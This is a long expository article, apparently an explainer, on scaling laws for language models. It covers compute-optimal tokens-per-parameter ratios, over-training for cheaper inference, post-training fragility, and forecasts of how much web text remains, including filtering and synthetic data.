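Before fitting anything, Videau and colleagues compared neighbouring runs to see whether the benefit of extra parameters changed with the amount of data. They used Farseer, another group's set of 404 runs on models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The benefit changed across the whole range and mostly grew with more data. The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on their own set of 134 runs. For models larger than any used in the fit, the average error on Farseer fell from 1.5 per cent with the additive formula to 0.5 per cent. On their own three largest runs, which exceeded the fitted range in both size and data, it fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent.

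A third group, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), has since found the same pattern in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, using models of 60 million to 271 million parameters. They report that simply adding the penalties leaves about three times as much error as their own fit, which corresponds to a k of about 0.27. At a value this low, the loss depends mostly on whichever of the two inputs is scarcer.

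On the original Chinchilla runs, however, k is 0.77 and the new formula predicts about as well as the old one. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning are part of the reason, since poorly chosen settings can hide the interaction. The interaction is probably real, but it is not yet clear how strong it is.

If it is real, a developer who adds only parameters gives up part of the gain those parameters would bring with more data. The method for finding the best split stays the same, because raising a sum to a power doesn't change where the sum is smallest. The power k also cancels out when we compare a small proportional increase in parameters with the same proportional increase in tokens, so the test for the limiting factor still works.

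The fitted constants do change, and the recommended ratio changes with them. On Farseer, for a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the additive formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled formula recommends 20 to 40. Estimates made from the runs without using either formula support the coupled one, and the best ratio falls by more than a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, however, the coupled formula gives a ratio that rises with compute.

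### Studies that use only one ratio

Since 2022, some researchers have trained every model in a scaling study at one fixed ratio and then fitted the loss formula to the results. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this is a mistake. Suppose every run has D = 20N, and that α and β are equal. The two penalties then merge into one:

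(A + B / 20^α) / N^α

The runs determine the value of the bracket, but infinitely many pairs of A and B give that value. The best ratio depends on B divided by A, so runs at a single ratio can't show whether a different one would be better. If α and β differ slightly, the runs can in principle separate A from B, but tiny errors in the measured losses cause large errors in the estimates of A and B.

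Kricheli and colleagues tested the effect of coverage with about 1,900 models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5, and the other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. Fits to the second set predicted new runs better in 97 per cent of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the two sets gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.68 for the best model size, despite using the same architecture and training recipe. The 0.68 isn't trustworthy either, because that fit put the loss floor at zero.

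These are tiny models, and when the team repeated the comparison on ten public collections of training runs, the wider design did better only about half the time. The algebra is certain for studies with a single ratio, but it is still unknown how much narrow coverage distorts fits for models with billions of parameters.

Of 24 published study designs that Kricheli and colleagues checked, 13 failed their test for sufficient spread. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so the figure of 20 isn't a product of this flaw, though some rival figures may be. MiniCPM's developers found that their family of small models needed a ratio higher than 20, and attributed this to improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got results close to Chinchilla's. The MiniCPM study covered only ratios from 10 to 60, and its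 design is one of the 13 that failed.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in the formula, training setup or curve fitting can change a study's conclusions. Many of the papers omit details that other researchers would need to check those conclusions.

### How the ratio moves with the text

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of data quality in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 datasets from the same web crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the pages. They trained more than 2,000 models and fitted the additive formula separately for each dataset. The next table shows five of the filtered datasets. Each filter was added to the earlier ones, except that the last two are alternatives to each other.

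| Dataset | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Change in best ratio with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting corpus | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.1 times |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.5 times |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.3 times |
| Only highly linked pages kept | 0.34 | 0.66 | 2.1 times |
| Exact duplicates removed instead | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.4 times |

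On the starting corpus, parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate, as in the Chinchilla study. After filtering, the exponent for tokens is roughly twice the exponent for parameters. At the compute budget of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best ratios of tokens to parameters for different datasets differ by a factor of up to 182.

I would not trust that last figure, for reasons that the earlier studies make plain.

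Ardalani and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size for every model, a kind of shortcut that distorted the 2020 exponent. With a million tokens per batch, their shortest runs took only 100 steps. Some of the fits put the loss floor as low as 0.05, which would make text almost perfectly predictable. Llama 3.1's compute budget is about 20,000 times the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, the top of their range for filtered text. Over a 20,000-fold increase in compute, the difference in exponents between the table's first two rows is enough to multiply a gap in the tokens-per-parameter ratio by 34.

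The fits for rewritten text have more plausible floors, of about 1.4 to 1.5, but they also give different ratios. At Gopher's compute budget, the published constants imply roughly 100 tokens per parameter for ordinary web pages, 220 for pages rewritten as questions and answers, and 60 for a mixture with one third rewritten text. Rounding in the constants could change each of these ratios by a third or more. Because the training recipe was the same for every dataset, the text itself probably affects the ratio, but it is unclear by how much.

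Studies also disagree on whether cleaner text needs more tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, found that better data favours larger models and fewer tokens. It reported an exponent of 0.58 for model size on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues got 0.52. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. Theories that tie the exponents to word frequencies don't explain much. Across Ardalani and colleagues' filtered datasets, the steepness of the word-frequency curve had a correlation of −0.37 with the size exponent α and almost none with the data exponent β.

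### Optimisers and architectures

The clearest evidence on optimisers is still Porian and colleagues' tuning experiment, in which better settings for the same optimiser narrowed the range of best ratios from 10–39 to 14–16. Comparisons between different optimisers are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues trained most of their models' parameters with a variant of the newer optimiser Muon. Their constants imply about 20 tokens per non-embedding parameter for models with 100 million to 300 million of them, and about 10 at Gopher's budget, which is far larger than those of their runs. Their corpus and formula also differ from Hoffmann and colleagues', so the optimiser may not have contributed to the lower figure.

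Large changes in architecture can matter a great deal. Porian and colleagues cite a study of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, in which the best model size grew only as C^0.35, so data had to grow much faster than parameters.

### Which part of the rule is robust?

In all of these studies, including the 2020 study and the fits with the strangest constants, parameters and training tokens both grow with compute. It is less certain that they grow at the same rate. Equal growth has good support for ordinary web text and well-tuned transformers, the standard design for language models, where the exponents for model size are close to 0.5. Some simplified mathematical models of learning also give exactly 0.5. If Ardalani and colleagues' results hold up under better tuning, data should grow faster than parameters for some filtered corpora.

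Twenty tokens per parameter is a reasonable estimate for one recipe, corpus and range of compute. The best ratio is hard to measure because, as the calculation for Gopher's budget showed, a model half or twice the best size does almost as well. Halving the size at a fixed budget doubles the tokens, which quadruples the ratio. Any ratio between about 5 and 70 is therefore nearly as good as the best one at Gopher's budget. Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were far below that range, so the case that they had too little data for their size doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

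## Why are most models now trained on far more data than the compute-optimal amount?

Most recent models are far above that range. Huang and colleagues looked up 257 base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further) whose developers report both parameter and training token counts.

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
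| Dense, 1 billion to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 billion to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture of experts, per active parameter | 1,640 |

Researchers call a model over-trained if it was trained on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Developers over-train models on purpose because they also pay to run the finished model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Adding the cost of use

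A developer pays for training once, but every token that the finished model reads or writes takes more compute. Running a model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, compared with 6N in training. If the model processes T tokens over its lifetime, the total is:

total compute = 6ND + 2NT

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, used this sum to turn Hoffmann and colleagues' problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that reach it with the least total compute. The answer has to come from a numerical search, but a simple condition shows how it behaves. Raising N by 1 per cent raises the whole cost by 1 per cent, while raising D by 1 per cent raises only the training part. At the cheapest combination, the two reductions in loss must be in the same proportion as these two increases in cost:

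αA / N^α = (1 + T / 3D) × βB / D^β

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and this reduces to the earlier balance equation. As T grows, the left side has to exceed the right by more. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore stop adding parameters at a point where they would still lower the loss more than extra data would.

Suppose a developer wants a model as good as the best one that could be trained with Gopher's compute budget. The table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants to show how to reach the same loss with the least compute.

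| Tokens processed in use | Best parameters | Best training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | – |
| 1 trillion | 57 billion | 1.7 trillion | 30 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 34 billion | 3.7 trillion | 110 | 28% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 625 | 61% |

Light use hardly changes the best model size or the amount of training text, but with 100 trillion tokens of expected use, the best model is less than a third of the original size and needs almost ten times as much training text. Sardana and colleagues got similar results using Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would save 28 per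 cent of the total compute for training and use.

The case for small models is even stronger when measured in money. A model generates tokens one after another, so the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 per cent of their peak speed in training but only 1 per cent when generating text. For 2 trillion tokens of use, they found that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3 per cent more operations than the best choice for that level of use, but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest choice.

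These calculations require the developer to guess demand before training starts. They also assume that people would use a large model as often as a small one of equal quality, although the small one usually answers faster.

Developers sometimes choose a model's size in advance to suit the hardware it will run on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models. The smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, is for phones, and the 3.7-billion and 7-billion models are for ordinary computers. The team trained four of the models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. If other developers also reuse one corpus for a whole family, this would help explain why the medians in the survey fall as models get larger.

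Over-training only makes sense if small models keep learning. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, some at much higher ratios of tokens to parameters than Hoffmann and colleagues had tried. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones were still improving at their highest tested ratios, which were at most 1,000. Average scores on a large set of benchmarks rose too. However, the models improved more slowly at these ratios than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter.

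### Parameters limit Llama 3 8B

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. As for Gopher, comparing the two penalties shows what limits the model, and the table does so with three sets of constants. The last row uses a different corpus from the other two, so its penalties can be compared with each other but not with those in the other rows.

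| Source of constants | Size penalty | Data penalty | Fall in loss if parameters double | Fall in loss if tokens double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.173 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.555 | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.015 |

With all three, parameters limit performance 2.5 to 5 times as much as data does. With the refitted constants in the second row, unlimited fresh text would lower the loss by only 0.032, which is less than the reduction from doubling the parameters. With the coupled formula that Huang and colleagues fitted, the ratio is about ten to one.

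The first two rows extrapolate far beyond the ratios in the runs they are based on. The third does not, although its formula poorly fits the smallest model's longest runs. The constants would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

Meta gave up a lot of quality to keep Llama 3 8B small. Training it took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule. According to the refitted formula, the same compute could have trained an 81-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, with a loss 0.054 lower, which is twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

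A 34-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens would have matched Llama 3 8B's predicted loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would need four times as much compute to process each token, so Llama 3 8B makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 11 trillion tokens in use. To be the cheapest model to train and run at that predicted loss, Llama 3 8B would need to process about 190 trillion. If each operation costs fifty times as much in generating tokens as in training, about 4 trillion generated tokens would be enough.

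Llama 3 8B is the strongest counterexample to the general claim that data limits large models, because more text would do little for it and more parameters would help a great deal. But parameter count limits it only because Meta chose a small size. Meta also trained a 405-billion-parameter model, so it could have built a larger model than the 8B.

Over-training also requires far more text. Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which would be enough for a model with 750 billion parameters at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer can use most of the available text to train models that gain little from the last few trillion tokens.

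### Which parameters count in a mixture of experts?

The comparison is harder for mixtures of experts because they have two parameter counts, total and active. The next table shows four of the models in *K2-Horizon*. Its parameter counts exclude the embedding table and output layer, and its token counts exclude the roughly 1.9 trillion tokens of training that follow the main pretraining run.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
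|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, dense | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 22 trillion | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 32B, dense | 32.2 billion | 32.2 billion | 22 trillion | 680 | 680 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 4.7 billion | 36.2 billion | 22 trillion | 4,700 | 610 |
| 375B, mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | 376 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 40 |

The largest model is heavily over-trained if only active parameters are counted, but its ratio of tokens to parameters is only twice Chinchilla's if all parameters are counted. The survey's median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter would also be lower if all parameters were counted, so it can't be compared directly with the medians for dense models.

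The 32B and 36B models provide some evidence on whether active or total parameter count matters. The K2 Team trained both on the same data, and the 36B model matches the dense 32B model or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark, with only a seventh of its active parameters. If only active parameters counted, the refitted formula would give the 36B model a size penalty of 0.21 and the dense model one of 0.11. That difference is about four times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which makes nearly equal scores unlikely, so the inactive parameters probably add a lot.

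The comparison can't show exactly how much the inactive parameters add. The 36B model also has a new attention design, including experts inside the attention layers, that the dense model lacks and that may account for some of its strength. The benchmark scores also reflect the training after pretraining. The team reports that the loss curves of the four models trained on the same corpus nearly coincide after normalisation. This suggests that dense and sparse models learn at a similar relative pace, but it doesn't show how many dense parameters an inactive one is equivalent to.

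The cost of running a mixture of experts depends on both its total and its active parameters, because the chips have to hold the inactive parameters in memory too. The final weights of the 36B model take up 75 gigabytes, slightly more than the 70 gigabytes of the dense 32B model. A mixture of experts therefore suits a data centre with many users better than a phone or laptop with little memory.

In a data centre, a mixture-of-experts model is an alternative to over-training a small dense model. Adding experts can reduce the performance lost by having too few parameters, while the number of operations per token stays almost the same. A developer with enough memory can relax the size limit that constrains Llama 3 8B without adding much computation per answer. "Parameter count" is then too vague a name for the limiting factor, because the number of active parameters (those used for each token)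 may be capped while the total can still grow.

### Are over-trained models more fragile?

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions and good answers. Many also quantise it, storing each parameter in fewer bits to save memory and generate text faster. Both steps change the parameters, and there is evidence that such changes harm over-trained models more.

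In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token copy then performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

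They did not find this effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion training tokens. But that is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect began in OLMo-1B at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would not show it until about 17 trillion tokens, which is less than the K2 Team used for its 7B model.

Quantisation matters for the economics because it is another way to make a model cheaper to run. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 million to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens and then rounded their weights to fewer bits. They fitted this formula for the rise in loss:

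rise in loss = K × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P / 0.59)

Here P is the number of bits per parameter and K is a constant. Doubling the training tokens makes the damage from quantisation about 42 per cent worse, and removing one bit makes it more than five times worse. Past some point, extra pretraining would make the quantised model worse overall. At 8 bits, that point is far beyond any realistic amount of data. Kumar and colleagues found that the effect starts to matter at about 5 bits, for models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter.

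Later work attributes much of the damage from quantisation to the learning rate. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured this damage throughout the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the damage stayed roughly level for most of that period, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and found similar damage in every run.

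Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in fine-tuning. SmolLM3 began to lose much more of its general ability after fine-tuning at exactly the point in pretraining where its learning rate started to fall. They explain this by sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. For a small move, the rise is roughly:

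rise in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness in that direction

With a high learning rate, the optimiser takes large steps and overshoots in sharp regions, so it can settle there only after the learning rate falls. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't prove that this decay causes the damage.

Learning-rate decay is probably not the whole explanation. In a controlled experiment with models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, the learning rate fell gradually over most of each run, so runs with more tokens also had longer decays and spent more steps at low learning rates.

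If the training recipe causes most of the problem, developers can fix it without giving up over-training. *K2-Horizon* and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) both describe pretraining without the usual learning rate decay. The K2 Team kept the learning rate constant in five of its six pretraining runs and averaged the last few saved copies of each model instead, but lowered the rate in the next stage. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging several copies also reduces quantisation damage.

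Another remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the optimiser moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. This steers the model towards flatter regions of the loss surface but roughly doubles the computation per step. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used it only for a final 50 billion tokens, on a billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion. Compared with the standard recipe, the model lost 31 per cent less of its general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40 per cent less after quantisation to 4 bits.

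## How much training text is there, and can filtering or synthetic text stretch it?

Over-training increases the demand for text, so developers could use up everything on the public web sooner. The usual reference on when this might happen is a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80 per cent chance that the largest training sets would match this stock between 2026 and 2032.

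### How Epoch AI counted the web

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so Villalobos and colleagues used rough figures to estimate how much text it holds. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive that most open training sets draw on, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Together, these figures give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion. The interval around that median is wide, mainly because the index could hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

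Another estimate starts from internet users instead of web pages. User statistics from large platforms suggest that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the yearly amounts, on the assumption that the average internet user writes about the same amount every year, gives a total for all years. This total includes text that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web.

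| Source | Median, in trillions of tokens | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

The last two rows count one image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens.

The forecast starts with the figure for the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues first reduced it because many pages are of little use for training. From two filtering studies, they judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then raised the total because a model can learn from the same text more than once, and assumed that repetition could make a dataset worth at most five times its size.

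The figure of 300 trillion therefore includes repeats. If a fifth of the indexed web is good enough to train on, that fifth holds only about 100 trillion unique tokens. The other 200 trillion represent the value of training on them again.

### When would training runs use it all?

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, whose training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest sets had reached roughly 10 trillion tokens. They averaged this trend with a projection based on future training compute. A developer who trains at 20 tokens per parameter has N = D/20, so the rule C = 6ND gives:

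D = √(20C / 6)

In the median case, demand for training text catches up with supply in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. By this formula, that run would train a model with 20 trillion parameters on about 410 trillion tokens.

Over-training uses up the stock of text sooner. With five times as many tokens per parameter, training with the same compute takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the stock runs out in 2027. With 100 times as many, which Villalobos and colleagues thought could be profitable under some assumptions about demand, it would have run out in 2025.

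If demand for training text grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock twice as large lasts only about ten months longer. The huge uncertainty about the number of web pages therefore shifts the date when the text runs out by only a few years.

Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Developers could keep adding parameters while training on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula to calculate that this could improve models as much as spending about 100 times more compute with the best balance of parameters and data. After that, adding parameters would achieve almost nothing.

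An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, was too pessimistic. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. That year, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and plenty of text remained. The 2022 version assumed that books, papers and other selected sources made up about half of all high-quality text. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, which increased the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text increased it by another factor of two to five. Both corrections came from new findings about what text models can use, so the new estimate could also change substantially even if the amount of text does not.

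### What developers have used since

If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would reach 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. Published figures are much lower. According to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list on a personal website, Arcee used 17 trillion tokens for Trinity Large in 2025. The K2 Team's shared corpus has 22 trillion. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion, and DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion. DeepSeek's total, the largest of these, is little more than twice Llama 3's and about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimated stock.

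Published averages still show training sets growing rapidly, 2.5-fold a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and 2.7-fold in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025). But these averages include years when training sets were tiny, so they can't show whether the pace has lasted. The largest training sets may also belong to developers who don't publish dataset sizes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, describe large-scale pretraining as using hundreds of trillions of tokens, but only in an analogy that names no model.

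Epoch AI now considers it plausible that developers will exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027, though no published training set comes close to using all of it. In the same report, Epoch AI says the use of human text might slow down because developers are moving compute into reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. It reports that for DeepSeek's R1 model, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of tokens of generated text.

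Developers who rely on public archives may be closer to the limit than the comparison with 300 trillion suggests. If 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens is usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, a range that includes all four published totals. The match is rough because those training sets also contain code, licensed material or synthetic text. But it may explain how high-quality text can already limit pretraining, as Huang and colleagues write, when so much of the web is apparently unused. Much of the unused text is low in quality or difficult to collect.

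### Text outside the estimate

Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same. Adding both to an upper estimate for the indexed web gives about three quadrillion tokens, but using them would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using private messages would also seriously violate people's privacy. Several competing companies hold this text, so no single developer is likely to train on all of it.

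The estimate counts pages that Google has indexed, including some that are unavailable in practice because the sites' owners now refuse to let AI companies' crawlers collect them. A developer has to license that text or do without it. Microsoft AI, for example, used both licensed and public text.

The amount of text also varies widely between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share holds for tokens, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, less than half of Llama 3's training set. A model can learn many things from English text and use them in Chinese, but a developer who wants mostly Chinese text would run short of it well before 2028.

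Epoch AI's view of images and video has changed. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that there were too few images and videos to prevent a shortage of training data. *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio could expand the public stock tenfold or more. These estimates depend on how many tokens an image counts as, which is partly a matter of convention. They also don't show whether training on video makes a model much better at tasks that involve text.

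Developers could in theory pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What filtering is worth

A cheaper option is to get more from existing text. Layout and scripts make a web page 10 to 20 times larger than its plain text, so developers first extract the words. They then remove duplicates and pages that fail simple tests, such as checks for broken formatting. Some also score the remaining pages, using either a small language model to measure how predictable the text is or a classifier to estimate which pages will improve a model trained on them.

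Villalobos and colleagues describe a study that shows how severe such filtering can be. The researchers first used standard filters to cut Common Crawl to 20 per cent of its original size, then got the best results by using a perplexity score to discard half of what was left. Using the discarded text seemed no better than repeating the 10 per cent they kept.

Patel and Han measured the gains from such work over time. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training corpus and a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings). The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest corpora, such as Ultra-FineWeb, contain pages that trained classifiers selected from crawls of the whole web.

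They then trained models on combinations of corpora and recipes from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated runs with different random seeds.

At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0 times, so a model trained on the 2025 corpus needed about a twelfth of the compute to do as well as one trained on the 2019 corpus. Better model recipes improved compute efficiency 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so new data helped old recipes too. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

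The experiment was small. Gopher's training took almost 58,000 times as much compute as the largest run, which used 10¹⁹ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more text than that, so a run at this ratio would not have exhausted it. The 12-fold gain therefore mainly measures how much a model learns from each token, and is weak evidence about the benefit of a larger corpus.

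Patel and Han doubt that the gain would be as large for bigger models. A small model has little capacity, and low-quality text uses up some of it. A large model may be able to absorb almost all the text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that an over-trained model would have to be trained on it dozens of times. Consistent with this, *K2-Horizon* reports that the K2 Team used more web text because they chose their data mix by predicting benchmark scores at full scale instead of relying on small experiments.

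The experiment's small scale probably also understates the value of better recipes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past efficiency gains to innovations that help more as compute grows. Patel and Han think the main benefit of model research was to make larger runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure. The choice of test may also favour data, because developers select recent corpora partly by how much they improve benchmark scores, and the experiment compared corpora by benchmark scores.

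Even if the full 12-fold gain carried over to large models, filtering would not keep up with demand. When parameters and data grow together, cutting compute to a twelfth reduces both parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.5. Better corpora would then have reduced the text needed for a given score by about 19 per cent a year over these six years, while demand in Epoch AI's forecast grows by 140 per cent a year. Villalobos and colleagues are even less optimistic, citing one study in which removing poor text helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which it helped about as much as adding 20 per cent more data.

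### Making synthetic text

Developers can also have a language model write new training text, mainly in three ways. The model can rewrite a web page, perhaps in clearer prose or as a dialogue. It can turn a document into questions with answers. It can also write worked solutions to problems in mathematics or programming, and a program or another model can check the solutions.

A rewritten page contains few facts that weren't in the original. It can still help, because a model may learn a fact better from several different phrasings than from one sentence repeated. Worked solutions can add more information. If a model tries a difficult problem 20 times and a program finds the one correct answer, the check adds information that the model couldn't reliably produce in a single attempt. Villalobos and colleagues found the best evidence for synthetic data in mathematics, programming and games,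 where answers are easy to check. They were less sure that it would work as well for ordinary prose.

Some developers now use synthetic text for a large part of pretraining. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens, equal to almost half of the corpus that four of its models share. This synthetic text includes math solutions and dialogues, explanations of code, invented programming tasks, and examples of planning and game-playing. For Trinity Large, the *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens out of 17 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are web text, so developers no longer use the method only for subjects with checkable answers.

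K2-Horizon's largest model matches or beats similar open models on many benchmarks, which makes it hard to argue that large amounts of synthetic text ruin a model. But we can't tell from its scores how good it would have been with 10 trillion more tokens of human text. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion human-written tokens, so some developers can still build a large corpus without synthetic text.

Kiyomaru, Oda and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models with Synthetic Data*. They wanted to train Japanese models but had enough Japanese web text for only a small part of a fixed token budget. They filled the rest with synthetic Japanese, repeats of the Japanese web text, or English web text. Synthetic Japanese worked best, and came close to matching models that had enough additional human-written Japanese to fill the whole budget.

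This is good evidence that synthetic text can help more than repeating existing text, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had access to models that already wrote fluent Japanese. Text from such a model carries knowledge from everything it was trained on, so the new model was indirectly learning from a much larger corpus. A developer training the strongest model has no stronger model to generate the text, so some of the benefit might disappear, except where a program can check the answers.

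The quantity of synthetic text is unlikely to be the problem. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so generating synthetic text with a model the same size as the one being trained adds at least a third to the training compute for each synthetic token. Discarding failed attempts or using another model to judge them adds more.

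### Model collapse

A more serious worry is that models could get worse if they train on the output of earlier models. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), a blog post, describes a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect in several types of model. With each generation, rare material disappears and the output becomes blander and less varied.

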